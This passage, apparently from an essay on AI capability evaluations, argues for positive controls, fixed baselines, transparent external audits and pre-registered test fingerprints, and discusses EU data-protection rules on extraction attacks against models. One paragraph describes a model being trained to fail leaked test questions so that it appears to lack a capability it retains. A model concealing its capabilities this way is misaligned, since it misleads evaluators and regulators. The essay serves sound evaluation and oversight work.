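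Comparing each model only with the last one can miss gains that build up over several releases. If a gain of 3 points on some test counts as modest, five releases can add 15 points without any single comparison causing concern. Clinical researchers have the same problem when they accept each new drug because it is not much worse than the one before. The solution is to keep comparing new models with a fixed reference.

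The Mythos 5.2 exercise is harder to interpret. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic says the model didn't necessarily cause this. If it didn't, better software might have raised the scores.

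A positive control would help here. Anthropic could take a harmless design already known to work, write it up in the same format and slip it in among the reports. A score of 3 out of 10 for another report would be evidence of a weak plan if the graders gave the control a 9, but not if they gave it a 4, because they could then hardly distinguish good plans from bad ones. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have triggered the threshold and doubts that this kind of grading would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

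The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy. Anyone comparing a finding from September with one from the spring has to check that both use the same threshold.

The Opus 5.5 card's finding on hacking is closer to the vague conclusion about the letters. The summary's only statement on the subject, besides a comparison of the model's scores with those of earlier models, is "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Readers can't tell from this how hard anyone looked or what would have counted as an indication.

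METR (2026) is a better model of a short report. METR, an independent organisation, tested whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. In its summary, METR states that it had access to an interface to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the system card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's might think an outsider had confirmed the finding.

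### Failed attacks in European data protection law

In Europe, whether privacy law applies to a model can also depend on a claim of absence. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

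The opinion treats resistance to attacks as one kind of evidence alongside others, such as how the developer selected its data, whether it trained with a method such as differential privacy, and how it filters outputs. The attacks it mentions include membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction. It also states the main limitation of this evidence, which is that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

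The developer carries the burden of proof, so the default assumption is again that the capability or data trace is present. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The standard also requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the data. The hypothetical audit of the letters would probably not meet it, since its margin allowed up to 19 exposed patients. The company would need to examine the most exposed letters individually or rely on a proof that covers every letter.

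The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", however, so it sets no margin. The documentation it describes includes who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. It doesn't specifically require the attack's success rate on a model known to hold the data. A regulator could and should ask for that rate anyway, because "to what extent" means little without it.

The opinion also allows the level of testing to depend on who can reach the model, so a public model may need more testing than one that only employees use. A later ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), is consistent with this approach. The court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because some recipients may have no reasonable way to identify the people. The case wasn't about AI, but if courts extend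 the reasoning to models, a model might be anonymous for a customer who can only ask it questions and not for the company that still keeps the letters. Anyone claiming that data is absent from a model would then need to specify the attacker for legal as well as statistical reasons.

### What developers can withhold

Some details should stay out of a public report. If an evaluator publishes the prompt that got a model to explain a dangerous procedure, others can use it as an attack. In an unlearning audit, listing the 12 flagged letters could reveal which patients' letters were used.

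Prandi and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data and inflate scores. For a claim of absence, the more worrying case is a developer that trains its model to refuse or fail the leaked questions. The model then appears to lack the capability, but it may still answer the same questions when they are reworded. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping evaluation material secure so that developers can't game it.

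These are good reasons to withhold content, but a reader mostly needs counts to judge power. Reporting that an attack succeeded on 9 of 10 positive controls, took 300 hours and failed 3 times on the target would not help anyone build a weapon. Of the nine fields, only the lists of attacks and of what nobody tested could help an attacker much. The evaluator can describe both in general terms and still inform the reader, for example by reporting "fine-tuning on expert demonstrations" without publishing the demonstrations.

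A test can also be partly public. McCaslin and colleagues accept an example with its dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. Reed and colleagues point to a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one question would have shown them which it was.

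For everything else, STREAM lets the developer share the details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. But a statement that the institute "reviewed the methodology" is another vague conclusion. It would be far more useful if the developer handed over the prompts, the transcripts and the attack, and the institute ran the attack on controls that it had made and the developer had never seen. The institute could then publish the two success rates and keep the rest confidential.

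This needs trust on both sides, since the developer risks having its model stolen and the auditor may depend on the developer for future access. Song and colleagues' research priorities include secure infrastructure for outside audits, which would protect developers' intellectual property. An easier precaution, already available, is for the developer to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions, analysis plan and margin before testing. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the files contain, but an auditor who later receives them can use it to check that nobody changed them after the results came in.
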